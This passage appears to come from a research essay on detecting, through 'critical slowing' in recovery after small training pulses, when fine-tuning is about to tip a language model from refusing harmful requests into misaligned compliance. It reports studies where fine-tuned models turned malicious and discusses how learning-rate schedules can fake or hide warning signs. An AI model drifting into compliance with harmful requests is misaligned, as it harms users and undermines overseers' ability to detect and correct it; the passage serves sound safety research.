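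The closest measurement of slowing in a language model concerns grammar rather than disposition. In *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, Nakaishi, Nishikawa and Hukushima (2024) generated 10,000 texts at each of many temperatures with a model of 160 million weights, and tracked the probability that the word at each position was a proper noun. This probability settled quickly at low temperatures, where the texts were repetitive, and at high temperatures, where they were incomprehensible. It took longer to settle at temperatures near 1, near the boundary between these two kinds of text.

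Correlations also lasted much longer near a temperature of 1 than at higher temperatures. Correlations between proper nouns fell roughly as distance to the power −0.2, so the distance had to grow 32-fold to halve them. Nakaishi and colleagues measured both relaxation and correlation over time, which a test of slowing should do. They didn't disturb the text and watch it recover, and the frequency of proper nouns isn't a disposition. But their result shows that slowing can occur near a threshold in text from a model with fixed weights, so it would be reasonable to look for the same effect in refusal.

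### A repeated-pulse test

During fine-tuning, researchers could apply the same small pulse at successive checkpoints and time the model's recovery. Two earlier experiments come close. In the first, *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), researchers trained BERT with a penalty that suppressed its usual way of representing grammar, then removed the penalty at different times. If they removed it before the model began to adopt an alternative strategy, the model could still recover the usual one. Removing it during that change damaged the model most, and removing it afterwards did limited damage. The experiment measured the quality of the resulting models, not how quickly they recovered.

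Hu and colleagues interrupted the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-weight model with brief training on worked solutions. Interrupting early improved the final results, while interrupting late caused a sharp drop in performance that reversed when reinforcement learning resumed. According to their appendix, the early interruption used 3,933 solutions at a learning rate of 0.00003, and the late one used 798 solutions at 0.00005. Hu and colleagues nevertheless describe the two interruptions as identical and attribute the contrast to timing alone. The resumed training also rewarded correct answers, so the model may have recovered because it was retrained.

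A better test would train an aligned model on a mix in which the share of bad advice rises slowly. At regular intervals, the researchers would make two copies of the model. They would train the first for a few steps on a fixed set of answers that comply with harmful requests, and the second for the same number of steps on neutral data. Both copies would then train on the same neutral data, in the same order and at the same fixed learning rate. The difference between their log-odds of refusing would show how much of the first copy's shift toward compliance remained.

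A pulse of 1 in log-odds would lower a refusal rate of 95% to about 87%. The same examples may move a fragile model further than a robust one, so the researchers should report the half-life of the difference rather than the time until refusal returns to a fixed level. In the two-well system, the half-life of a tiny pulse is 0.35 time units at h = 0, 0.81 at h = −0.3 and 3.6 at h = −0.38. At h = −0.38 the boundary is only 0.11 away, so a pulse that was harmless at h = 0 could push the system across it.

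If the bad advice in the mix makes the aligned state fragile, switching to neutral data may restore the stability that the researchers want to measure. A second pair of copies should therefore continue on the current mix, with the share of bad advice held constant. The main run should never receive a pulse, because traces of earlier pulses could change its response to later ones.

A short pulse may also test only part of the model. Luo and colleagues explain the fast early effects of fine-tuning with a simplified model that learns to use its existing internal features differently while the features stay fixed. Refusal might therefore keep recovering quickly while the features behind it slowly decay. Tracking those features in the main run would help detect this decay.

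To measure false alarms, the researchers need other runs with pulses at the same steps but a training mix that never changes. They should fix the rule for an alarm in advance, such as a half-life that stays above twice its starting value for two checkpoints. If none of 20 unchanging runs raises an alarm, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 14%. With 60 such runs, the limit falls to about 5%. They should count every run, whether or not its disposition changes, because selecting the runs that changed would favor chance trends.

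The half-life must also warn earlier or more reliably than the average log-odds of refusing, which is much easier to measure. In beehives, the average temperature gave slightly better warning than the signs of slowing did. If the half-life passes this test, it would be a useful warning sign, but researchers would still need a loop test to show whether a second stable state exists.

### How the learning rate can fake or hide slowing

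The learning rate has to stay fixed because it affects recovery directly. Near a stable state, a simple version of training changes a small displacement u at each step according to

u′ = (1 − ηc)u + ηξ

where η is the learning rate, c is the strength of the restoring force and ξ is random noise from the choice of training examples. The autocorrelation between steps is 1 − ηc, so lowering either η or c slows recovery. The table starts from ηc = 0.2.

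| Change | Autocorrelation | Half-life in steps | Variance relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Learning rate cut to a tenth | 0.98 | 34 | 0.09 |
| Restoring force cut to a tenth | 0.98 | 34 | 9.1 |
| Restoring force raised until ηc = 1.98 | −0.98 | 34 | 9.1 |

A lower learning rate produces false slowing, with the same autocorrelation and half-life as a real loss of stability, but the variance falls instead of rising. Many training runs lower the learning rate on a cosine schedule, one of the kinds that Zhang and colleagues tested. If the schedule ends at zero, the learning rate falls to about a tenth of its peak by 80% of the way through the run. A rising learning rate at the start of training can likewise hide real slowing.

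In the last row, the restoring force is so strong that each step overshoots the stable state and lands almost as far away on the other side. The model is close to losing stability even though the autocorrelation has fallen. *Predicting discrete-time bifurcations with deep learning* (2023) found this pattern in systems that change in separate steps, so researchers who watch only for rising autocorrelation could miss this kind of instability.

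A basin can also become narrower and steeper at the same time. Titus and Gelbaum (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, show that variance and autocorrelation then fall before a shift. Suppose the recovery rate doubles from 2 to 4 while the distance to the boundary halves from 1 to 0.5. With noise of σ = 0.4, the standard deviation falls from 0.20 to 0.14, but the boundary is 3.5 standard deviations away instead of 5, so the system is more likely to jump even though it recovers faster.

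Fast training leaves too little data to detect these warning signs. In the medical runs by Park and colleagues, malice began within seven or eight checkpoints. An autocorrelation estimated from eight values has a standard error of about 0.35, larger than the rise from 0.14 to 0.43 in the two-well system between h = 0 and h = −0.3. A steady trend in the disposition also raises autocorrelation and variance, so researchers have to remove the trend first, and eight points are hardly enough for that.

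Training more slowly would provide more checkpoints, but it could also prevent the change that researchers want to predict. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of its usual value, 76.5% of the misalignment disappeared, while the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.
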